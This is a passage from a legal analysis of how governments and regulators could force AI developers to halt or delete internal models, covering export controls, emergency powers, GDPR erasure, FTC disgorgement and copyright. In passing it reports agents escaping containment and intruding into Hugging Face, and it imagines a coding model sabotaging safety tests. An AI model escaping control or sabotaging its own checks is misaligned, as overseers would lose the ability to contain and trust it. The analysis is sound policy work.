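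California went furthest, and by early September its attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened a formal investigation of OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, noted that Bonta already had a binding agreement with OpenAI from the company's 2025 restructuring. That agreement requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. The state may therefore have a contractual claim against OpenAI that it would not have against other developers. Bonta subpoenaed the company at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

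California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November (Barmann 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, while telling the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. A misleading statement about how a developer manages catastrophic risk can also violate SB 53, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

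The title page of California's complaint against OpenAI cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, not SB 53. Under SB 53, the state could have sought at most $1 million per violation. The older laws let it ask a judge to restrict how OpenAI develops and tests its models.

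## US federal security, export and emergency powers

The federal government can also act against AI developers. In June 2026 it had no AI statute to rely on, so it used export control law to make Anthropic withdraw two new models within hours. It might also be able to use the Defense Production Act, which covers defence supplies, or the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which covers foreign threats. Congress did not write any of these three laws to stop a company from using its own product. An order telling American staff to stop using a model on American servers would need an ambitious reading of the Defense Production Act, which a court might well reject.

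### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and went to fewer customers.

On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, the company had to get a licence before giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* gives the stated reason as an unacceptable risk that the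 models would reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern.

The order also applied inside Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that it covered foreign nationals in the United States, including the company's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its customers by nationality, so it switched off both models for all customers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the practical effect a "global kill switch".

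David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

The order lasted 18 days. On 26 June the department dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved Mythos 5 users, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department noted in its letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported.

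This order was binding, and Greenberg Traurig describes it as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. But it restricted only who could access the models, so American citizens and permanent residents on Anthropic's staff could lawfully have kept using both throughout.

### How access for a colleague can count as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of sensitive civilian technology. Under the Export Administration Regulations, which contain the detailed rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

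If a chip company in San Jose would need a licence to send a design to India, it also needs one before showing the design to an Indian engineer who works in its San Jose office on a work visa. It needs no licence to show the design to an engineer with a green card, because the rules do not treat permanent residents as foreign persons.

For an AI model, much depends on what the employee can access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving someone the weights is probably a release of technology, because the weights and architecture together make up the entire working model. Letting someone prompt the model is less likely to be a release, because the user never sees the weights or code, and the Commerce Department has said in the past that potential access to technology is not a release. The department could respond that a rival can copy much of a model's ability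 by training on its answers (distillation). But the deemed export rules exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

A developer could also try to apply the object code exclusion to the weights, since they are numbers that a computer processes and no human can read. This argument is probably weaker than it first appears, because someone who takes a copy of the weights can retrain the model or remove its safeguards, which is closer to what an engineer does with source code.

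Export control law therefore fits a developer's own laboratory better than it fits the public service. Rozenshtein calls model weights the "cleanest fit" for these controls, but says that controlling them would not affect ordinary customers because the weights never leave the company's servers. It would affect employees who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents.

Export controls are also more complicated to apply when a developer has staff abroad. Sending a copy of the weights to an office in Dublin is plainly an export, but it is much less clear whether the controls apply if the weights stay in the United States and the Dublin engineers only send prompts. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreign customers who use American software over the internet, and Rozenshtein notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend them to remote access.

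### Whether model weights are controlled today

In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of the most capable closed models on the control list for the first time. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, before companies had to comply. The Anthropic letter has also been withdrawn, so as of early December 2026 no control list includes frontier model weights as such. General export rules still apply to them, including bans on supplying certain military users.

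The government can bring controls back quickly. The letter to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says that the Commerce Department has often used such letters to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The letters take effect at once, and the department does not publish them. It could send one to OpenAI or Google at any time, about a model that the public does not know about.

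The department cited two provisions, which HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes. One allows the department to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of use by, or diversion to, foreign military intelligence. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

Both provisions have limits. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the first concerns users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, yet the letter covered all foreign nationals, so a Canadian engineer needed a licence just as a Russian one did. Members of Congress questioned the use of the second provision in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), asking whether the department had gone through the interagency and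 public notice process in the statute. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the department, answered that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

A court might uphold a narrower letter, such as one that covered only weights and only nationals of the listed countries. But no export control letter could stop American staff from using the model in the United States, because that use is not an export. The department could at most make the work harder. Frontier developers employ many foreign researchers, and a company that suddenly lost a third of a project's team might suspend the project.

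### Requests, contracts and a possible regulator

Press reports from July 2026 referred to the government's "curbs" on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but only Anthropic had received an order. At the government's request, OpenAI made major changes to its newest Sol model before release, according to PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. Both companies protested that the government had asked for more than the risks justified.

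OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but the government had just shut down a competitor's main product, which made refusing hard. The request concerned the model's release. If the model was GPT-5.6 Sol, as the timing suggests, the changes did not stop OpenAI from running it with reduced safeguards in the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

Anthropic's June commitments are also hard to classify. They were not quite voluntary, because Anthropic made them to get a licence requirement lifted. But Axios reported that the government's letter did not elaborate on the commitments, and they refer to releases rather than internal use. If Anthropic broke them, the government's obvious remedy would be to send another letter reimposing the licence requirement.

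The government also used its position as a customer in February, when the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and Rozenshtein considers it legally dubious. Such a designation can lose a developer a great deal of business, but it limits what the government and its contractors buy and does not restrict what the developer runs in its own data centres.

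The White House was also considering a permanent regulator. PYMNTS described a proposal for an independent body under the Securities and Exchange Commission, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. In July the proposal was with the president's chief of staff, and it gave no one legal power over any model.

### The Defense Production Act

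The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Most of the act is temporary, and its main powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. A stopgap spending act extended them to 11 December, through a clause in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the spending act became law in early September. The main powers are therefore still in force in early December, but they will lapse within days unless Congress extends them again.

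The Defense Production Act could lapse again. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, it lapsed from October to November 2025. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that agencies cannot issue new priority contracts during a lapse, though they can arguably still place orders under some old ones.

The best-known power is the priority order. If the president considers it necessary or appropriate for national defence, the government can require a company to accept a contract and perform it before its other work. Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026) describes new priority-order rules for energy, published on 3 December. Companies must generally accept the orders, and a wilful violation is a crime. Because priority orders compel companies to perform work, they are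 poorly suited to halting an activity. The government could use one to buy an urgent security test of an internal model and insist that the developer's engineers do that first, but the model would keep running in the meantime.

The same section of the Act contains a less familiar power to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. This is the closest power to a stop order in the three laws, because the Commerce Department's regulations allow an allocation order to require a company to stop producing an item or to prohibit the use of selected items. In 1942 the War Production Board used a forerunner of this power to close most American gold mines so that miners and machinery could go to more useful metals.

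The gold mines also show the argument's weakness, because the board closed them to free scarce resources for the war, not because gold was dangerous. A developer would say that allocating means distributing things the country needs, and that the government does not want to use its misaligned model. The government might reply that the Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, and that a model which breaks into computer systems threatens it. But that reading goes well beyond the ordinary meaning of "allocate".

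The government might do better to allocate the computers. Advanced chips are scarce and the armed forces want more computing capacity, so the president could direct the cluster that runs the model to defence work. But the developer might move the model to another cluster, and a court could conclude that the need for computers was a pretext if officials had said publicly that they wanted the model stopped.

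The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a further condition as applying to these powers in general: the president must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Chips might pass that test, but a developer's misaligned model would not. In the text of the Defense Production Act, however, the condition applies to controlling the "general distribution" of a material "in the marketplace". The government could therefore argue that it does not apply to a model that has never been on a market. A pending House bill would also require a declared emergency or disaster.

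The government could not use the Act to seize the weights. The original law included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953.

The Defense Production Act may be more useful for finding out about internal models. Section 705 lets the president demand information, reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony when necessary to administer the Act, including to study whether American industry can support national defence. President Biden used the Act in October 2023 to require developers of the most powerful models to report on their training runs, the security of their weights and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the statutory power remained.

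A new demand could cover models used only internally, since the power does not depend on a sale. A developer might object that a safety audit has little to do with industrial capacity, but a company with military customers would find that hard to argue. Wilful refusal carries a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is too small to deter a large developer, but the risk of prison might deter its managers from refusing.

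The Act also allows voluntary agreements, under which competing companies can cooperate for national defence with some protection from antitrust law. Developers could in principle use one to agree on limits for internal models, but the government cannot make a company join.

### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the basis of most American economic sanctions. In a national emergency, its broad wording lets the president "prevent or prohibit" the use or transfer of property, among many other things. A model's weights are arguably property, so if the Act applied, it could support an order to stop using a model.

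The International Emergency Economic Powers Act has two requirements that an internal model will rarely meet. The president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" whose source is wholly or substantially outside the United States. A foreign country or foreign national must also have an interest in the property being regulated.

A model that an American company trained in America and that goes wrong on its own is a domestic threat. The government could argue that there is also a foreign threat, for example that Chinese intelligence services are likely to steal the weights. That would be a reasonable ground for ordering better security, but a weak one for ending internal use. Many developers have foreign investors, but this is weak evidence of a foreign interest in the model, because shareholders do not normally own a company's property. A foreign subsidiary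 with a licence to use the model would be better evidence.

The Harvard Law Review essay considers IEEPA an even weaker basis for the June order than export control law. It points to the Berman Amendment, which stops the president from using IEEPA to restrict trade in "informational materials" such as books and films. A developer could argue that a model's outputs, or the model itself, fall into that category. This limit would matter less for an internal model, because it protects imports and exports of information and the developer is not exporting any. The essay also considers a 2019 executive order, issued under IEEPA, on foreign threats to communications technology. That order targets technology coming into the country from foreign adversaries, so it has little bearing on a model made in the United States.

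### The October task force

President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, a week after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is joint head. The force is to coordinate the government's work on AI and, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), to consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others.

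The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump did not specify the task force's powers. A president's announcement does not give a task force legal authority over private companies, but its members can use the powers they already have. The director of national intelligence oversees the intelligence agencies and cannot give orders to a software company. The FTC can act against unfair and deceptive business practices, but its chairman needs the commission's vote and must follow a legal process.

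The force can therefore ask a developer to stop using a model but cannot order it to. Companies may still find its requests hard to refuse, as OpenAI apparently did over Sol. The force can also recommend that the Commerce Department send another export control letter or that the president invoke the Defense Production Act.

### Legal objections and the replies

A developer challenging an order would probably argue first that no statute authorised it. If the court agreed, the president would have to claim an inherent power to protect the country. The Supreme Court rejected such a claim in 1952, after President Truman seized steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. It held that he could not seize them without authority from Congress.

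Lawyers disagree about the export-control basis for the June order. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds the government's case persuasive, because a quick suspension prevents a leak of dangerous capabilities while officials work out the technical facts. The Harvard Law Review essay calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain". The essay seems right about ordinary users, but the government's case is stronger when applied to employees who handle the weights. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the controls before any judge had settled the question.

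Congress also made such cases harder to bring by exempting export control decisions from the statute companies usually use to challenge federal agencies. A developer would instead have to show that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

The most obvious constitutional complaint about the June order is lack of due process. Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, and it had no hearing before it had to act. The government could reply that the Constitution allows officials to act first when delay is dangerous. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1908, in a case about Chicago inspectors who wanted to destroy rotten poultry without a prior hearing. But the owner must be able to contest the decision afterwards, and a developer would need to know the government's reasons to do that. An order against a secret internal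 model would also attract less outside scrutiny. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, which would have been unlikely if they had not known the model existed.

Developers might also demand compensation, since the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. The owners of the closed gold mines demanded it and lost in 1958, when the Supreme Court held that the government had not taken the mines because it had only stopped the owners from working them. That precedent would help the government defend a temporary stop order. An order to hand over the weights would be harder to defend, because the Court decided in 2015 that the government owed raisin growers compensation when it required them to give up part of their crop.

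The free speech argument against regulation is stronger for models on sale than for internal ones. In 2000, in a challenge to export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. A developer could argue that this protection extends to model weights, and customers could claim a right to receive a model's answers. But the court also recognised that code performs functions as well as expressing ideas, which may give the government more room to regulate it. An agent that writes software inside a company and publishes nothing has no audience, and an order to stop it would not be based on anything it expressed.

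A company could have a better claim if officials had targeted it because of its opinions. Just Security noted speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which had already lost its Pentagon business. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities. An order that applied the same test to every developer would be much easier to defend.

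### The two test cases

If the Commerce Department had known of the warning signs at OpenAI in late May and June, it would have had some basis for a letter about the incident model. An agent that reaches the internet without permission might also send out valuable files, so the department could have found a risk that a foreign intelligence service would obtain the weights. The letter would have required licences for any foreign nationals among the few staff who used the model. It would not have prevented the intrusion, because their American colleagues could have continued the ExploitGym tests.

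A demand for information under section 705 might have done more good. If officials had known what to ask for, it could have made OpenAI disclose the warning signs in June. Officials might then have asked the company to suspend the tests, and OpenAI, which was already changing Sol at the government's request, might have agreed.

By the end of July OpenAI had locked the weights away. None of the three laws authorizes an order to delete them. The president could try to use an allocation order to stop OpenAI from running the model again, and the damage at Hugging Face would support an argument that the order protects infrastructure. IEEPA would not help, because it requires a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad, and this one came from San Francisco.

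The government would have an even weaker legal basis for acting against the hypothetical coding model. The model weakens safety tests inside an American company, which has no obvious connection with foreign military intelligence. If the Commerce Department sent a letter anyway, the developer would have to keep the weights from its foreign staff in California. The forty engineers in Dublin only use the model remotely, so they might be able to keep working unless the department's broad view of exports prevailed. The American engineers could still use the model to train its successor.

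Such a letter might even make the model more dangerous. Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, and the people who found this model's sabotage may include foreign nationals. The company would then have fewer people checking the model while giving it just as much work.

Under IEEPA, an Irish subsidiary with its own licence to use the model might meet the foreign-interest requirement, but there would still be no foreign threat. An allocation order would be more plausible if the developer sold its models to the armed forces, because a successor that had passed sabotaged tests could endanger military systems. But it would be simpler for the Pentagon to refuse to buy the successor until the developer stops using the old model to build it. Managers who kept the old model to save a few months might give it up rather than lose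 the contract.

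## Deletion orders under data protection, consumer and copyright law

Data protection, consumer and copyright law sometimes allow an order to delete a model's weights, which none of the US federal security powers does. These laws apply to how a company obtained or used data, and none requires the developer to have sold the model. A developer that trains a model on data it had no right to use may have broken the law before anyone uses the model.

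### Erasure under the GDPR

The GDPR covers any processing of personal data, including collecting it, training on it or merely storing it. Personal data is any information about an identifiable person, so a large collection of web text contains a great deal of it. A company needs a legal basis for processing, and developers that train on web text usually rely on "legitimate interest". To use this basis, a company must have a lawful and genuine interest, the processing must be necessary to pursue it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

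Each EU country has a data protection authority. If a company breaks the rules, Article 58(2) gives the authority a list of corrective powers, and three of them could affect an internal model:

- ordering the company to bring its processing into line with the GDPR;
- limiting the processing temporarily or permanently, including by a complete ban;
- ordering the company to erase personal data.

A company that ignores such an order can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €800 million.

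The GDPR's territorial limits are looser than those in the AI Act. It covers processing "in the context of the activities" of an office in the EU, even if the computers are elsewhere. It also covers companies without an EU office if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

In 2024, Ireland's data protection authority, which supervises many American technology companies, asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) what should happen to a model trained on unlawfully processed data. National authorities agree on common positions through the EDPB. According to its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), an authority may fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing or order the developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If that is impossible, it may order the developer to erase the whole dataset,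 "the AI model itself", or both. It can act without a complaint.

Deleting the model is a last resort, because any measure must be proportionate. The EDPB's opinion lists the factors to weigh: the risks to the people whose data the developer used, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data, and the technical and financial feasibility of the measure. An authority may also consider whether the developer could remedy the breach by retraining the model. For a frontier model, retraining without the unlawful data could cost hundreds of millions of euros, and a developer would cite that cost to argue for a milder order. The opinion guides the authorities but does not bind the courts.

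### Whether the weights contain personal data

A developer's best defence is that its finished model is anonymous. The EDPB accepts that a model trained on personal data can be anonymous, but only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract the training data about a person from the weights or that the model's answers would reveal such data. The developer has to produce evidence for this, such as the results of simulated attacks.

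If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and unlawful training does not make its later use unlawful. The EDPB adds that authorities can still take corrective measures over the training, and refers back to a passage that includes deleting the model among those measures. But an order to delete an anonymous model would be hard to defend, because the power to order erasure covers personal data and the model would contain none.

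An internal model may pass this test more easily than a public one. The EDPB says that authorities may expect different levels of testing for a public model, which unknown people can attack in unknown ways, and a model that only employees can use. But the test also covers people with direct access to the weights, including the developer's own staff and outsiders who gain access without permission. An engineer at a frontier developer is better placed to extract data than a customer who can only use a chat window. After the events of July 2026, a developer would also struggle to argue that its internal systems are securely isolated.

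Personal data about health, religion, politics and similar matters has stronger protection. The EDPB's opinion does not analyse this protection but cites a 2023 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice on data collected in bulk. Under that ruling, if a company cannot separate the sensitive items from the rest when it collects them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban on processing such data, unless an exception applies. Almost any large scrape of the web would be vulnerable on this ground.

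### The research exceptions

The GDPR's relaxed rules for scientific research apply only if the researchers put safeguards in place. They may then, for example, reuse data collected for another purpose, but they still need a legal basis.

Article 17(3)(d), the most important exception for deletion, lets a company keep data if erasing it would probably make its research impossible or seriously impair it. The authority's power to order erasure refers to Article 17, so the exception should limit that power too. A developer could argue that deleting a research model would end the research, and the GDPR's broad notion of scientific research would support that argument.

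The argument is weaker for a model that writes commercial code every day. It also fails against a ban on processing, because the article that lets authorities impose one does not refer to the exception. An authority could therefore let the developer keep the weights but forbid it to run the model.

### Orders against Clearview and OpenAI

In October 2022, France's data protection authority ordered Clearview AI to delete the data it held on people in France. Clearview, an American company, had copied billions of photographs from websites to build a face-search tool for police forces. The authority gave it two months to delete the data, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay. It also fined Clearview €20 million and told it to stop collecting data on people in France without a legal basis. Clearview denied that the GDPR applied to it. In 2023 the authority added a penalty of €5.2 million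 because the company had not shown that it had complied. Clearview had no office in the EU, so the authority could do little to force it to comply.

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. One of its objections was that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting data on a large scale to train its models. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

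Neither authority ordered a company to destroy a model. OpenAI complied by closing its service in Italy and changing it, while the model kept running elsewhere. This was possible because the authority's most urgent concern was the Italian public's use of the product. An internal model has no public service to close, so the authority would have to act against the training or the weights.

### The proposed changes to the GDPR

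The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026, did not change these powers. A companion proposal, which is not yet law, would amend the GDPR itself. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament will probably not settle its position until February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

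Under the Council's text, a new Article 88bis would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI models. KIberblick, a German news site on AI, takes this to mean that companies would still have to weigh their interest against those of the people concerned. The privacy group noyb argues in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"* (2026) that the company's interest would automatically prevail. KIberblick's reading is probably better, because this balancing test is part of the legal basis that the new article refers to. Even on that reading, an authority would find it harder to rule that training a model is unlawful in itself.

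The change for sensitive data might matter more. The Council would allow such data in a training set if it got there incidentally. A developer that found some would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The developer of an internal model could meet the second condition fairly easily, since it gives outsiders no access. The amendment would therefore weaken one of the stronger grounds for ordering deletion.

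PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case* notes that the European Data Protection Board adopted guidelines on web scraping for generative AI in July 2026, which narrowed the legal routes to scraped training data.

### The FTC's orders to destroy algorithms

American consumer law has already led to the destruction of models. Section 5 of the FTC Act gives the FTC power over unfair or deceptive business practices, and the agency's orders sometimes require a company to delete unlawfully obtained data together with the models built from it. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. In July 2023 a senior FTC official described it as a "significant part" of the agency's AI enforcement strategy, according to the law firm Mintz (2024).

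The remedy does not appear in any statute. Mintz reports that Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, derived it from the agency's power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law". The reasoning is that a company should not keep the benefit of data it had no right to use, and much of that benefit may be in a model trained on it.

The FTC first used the remedy in 2019, against the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica, which had obtained Facebook users' data by deception. The firm had to delete any algorithms or equations that came even partly from that data, but it was already bankrupt, so the order had little practical effect.

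**Everalbum (2021).** Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, told users it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. For most users, the feature was on by default and they could not turn it off. The company used faces extracted from users' photos to train face recognition technology that it offered to other businesses. It also kept photos it had promised to delete when users closed their accounts. The FTC brought a deception case, and the settlement gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy any models or algorithms it had developed wholly or partly with the improperly obtained data. As Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains, a model retains information from its training data, so deleting only the photos would have left the company with much of their value.

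**WW and Kurbo (2022).** WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo offered a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The government alleged that they had collected data from children under 13 without properly informing parents or getting their consent, which violates the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a law the FTC enforces. The companies had to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it. The government did not need to show that the algorithms were dangerous.

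**Rite Aid (2023).** Between 2012 and 2020 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or accused innocent customers. The FTC called this unfair and barred Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid also had to destroy the images and "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom" (quoted by Mintz).

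The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Algorithm disgorgement* describes two similar settlements. One, over Amazon's Ring cameras, covered algorithms built from videos that the company had unlawfully reviewed. The other was with an education company that had collected pupils' data.

The words "in whole or in part" could matter for internal models. If a developer uses a model built on unlawful data to generate training data for a successor, the successor also derives partly from that data. Read literally, an order with this wording would cover the successor, and perhaps every later generation. A developer would object that the link becomes too remote, and a court would probably limit how far the order extends. Still, this wording reaches further than the GDPR, under which an authority would have to show that the successor contains personal data or that its own training was unlawful.

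Nearly all of these companies settled, so the courts have had little chance to decide whether the FTC can impose the remedy on a company that refuses. A frontier developer would have much more to lose than a photo app, so it would be more likely to contest an order.

### The remedy since 2025 and the injury test

The FTC's best-known deletion orders all date from before 2025, and its leaders have since become more cautious. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* describes how the agency reopened and cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake product reviews. The order had not required Rytr to destroy a model, but the reversal shows that the FTC now wants evidence that consumers have been harmed before it calls an AI company's practice unfair.

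On 30 March 2026 Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, called the deletion of data and algorithms "the more extreme measures", according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. He added that no option had been ruled out and that a remedy had to solve the problem. The agency therefore still has the power, but seems unlikely to use it first against a leading American developer.

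The demand for evidence of harm comes partly from the statute. Since 1994 the FTC has been able to call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Congress added this test after a long dispute over the FTC's attempts to regulate on broader grounds of public policy. A model that stays inside a company has no consumers in the ordinary sense, so the FTC would need to link the model to an injury suffered by people outside the company.

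A deception claim does not require the same proof of injury, but it does require a misleading statement or omission that matters to consumers. If a developer promised its chatbot users that it would not train on their conversations and then trained an internal model on them, the case would look much like Everalbum's. It would not matter that the developer had never sold the model.

### When a US court can order copies destroyed

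Copyright law gives the owner of a work control over copying it, whether or not anyone sells the copy. Under section 503 of the US Copyright Act, a court can impound infringing copies while a case is pending and order their destruction in its final judgment. The section also covers the moulds, master tapes and other articles used to make such copies.

A rightholder could therefore argue that a model whose weights contain a protected book is itself a copy. A model that can reproduce the book on request without containing it might instead be an article for making copies, like a printing plate. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and sought the destruction of all GPT and other language models that incorporated its work.

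A court that finds infringement does not have to order destruction and could order payment instead. The developer can also argue fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. One factor is whether the copying harms the market for the original. An internal coding model does not offer novels or news articles to the public, so its developer would have a better fair use argument than a company whose chatbot competes with publishers.

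### Whether a trained model is a copy

Courts in Munich and London reached opposite results on this question within a week of each other in November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of well-known German songs. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) describes GEMA's argument that the models had memorised the lyrics, because ChatGPT repeated large parts of them word for word in answer to simple requests.

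The Munich court agreed, and held that storing the lyrics in the weights was a form of copying. European law permits copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court applied this exception to assembling the training data, but not to the training itself. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that OpenAI must stop reproducing the lyrics and stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI has appealed.

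In the London case, Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI over its image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claims about training because it had no evidence that any training took place in Britain, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. The High Court rejected Getty's remaining claim, that the model was an "infringing copy" which Stability had brought into the country. According to Adde's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2026), the evidence showed that the weights had never contained or stored copies of Getty's photographs.

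The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. The Munich court had evidence that a model could repeat particular songs, while the London court found that no photographs were stored in the weights. The legal questions also differed, because Getty had to show that the model was an infringing copy and GEMA had to show an act of copying. A court could accept both rulings and conclude that a model is a copy only of the works it has memorised.

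The Munich court took roughly that position on 31 July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American music generator. "Not all models memorize their training data", it wrote, in the translation that PPC Land quotes. GEMA's staff had entered the lyrics, a title and a musical style. For one song they needed 176 identical attempts to get the output they complained about, but the court still found that the model contained the song.

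Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* reports that the court barred Suno from storing the songs at issue in its models, offering in Germany the model trained on them, or copying them for training, even in the United States. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000. The court did not order Suno to destroy the model, but a company that cannot remove a song from the weights may have to retrain the model or stop keeping it in Germany. The ruling can be appealed. The ban on copying in the United States rested on a German statute that gives collecting societies a right to sue that ordinary authors and publishers do not have.

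The London ruling is not final either. Tobitt (2025) reported that Getty had permission to appeal on a point that a judge said had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. A case about Google's Gemini has also brought the question of memorisation before the EU's Court of Justice.

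### What Anthropic agreed to destroy

The largest copyright settlement over AI training, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, did not require Anthropic to delete or change its models. A group of authors had sued over books that Anthropic copied to build its Claude models. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that training on the books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not.

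Anthropic settled that September for at least $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. It also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, along with the copies it had made from them. The settlement did not require it to destroy or retrain any model.

The authors had little prospect of getting more, because the judge had already approved the training itself. But the outcome also reflects what copyright owners usually want, which is payment or a licensing deal. They use the threat to a model mainly to get one. GEMA began offering AI companies a licensed music dataset shortly before it won against Suno. A private claimant who accepts money has no reason to insist that a dangerous model be deleted.

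### Unlawful data and dangerous models

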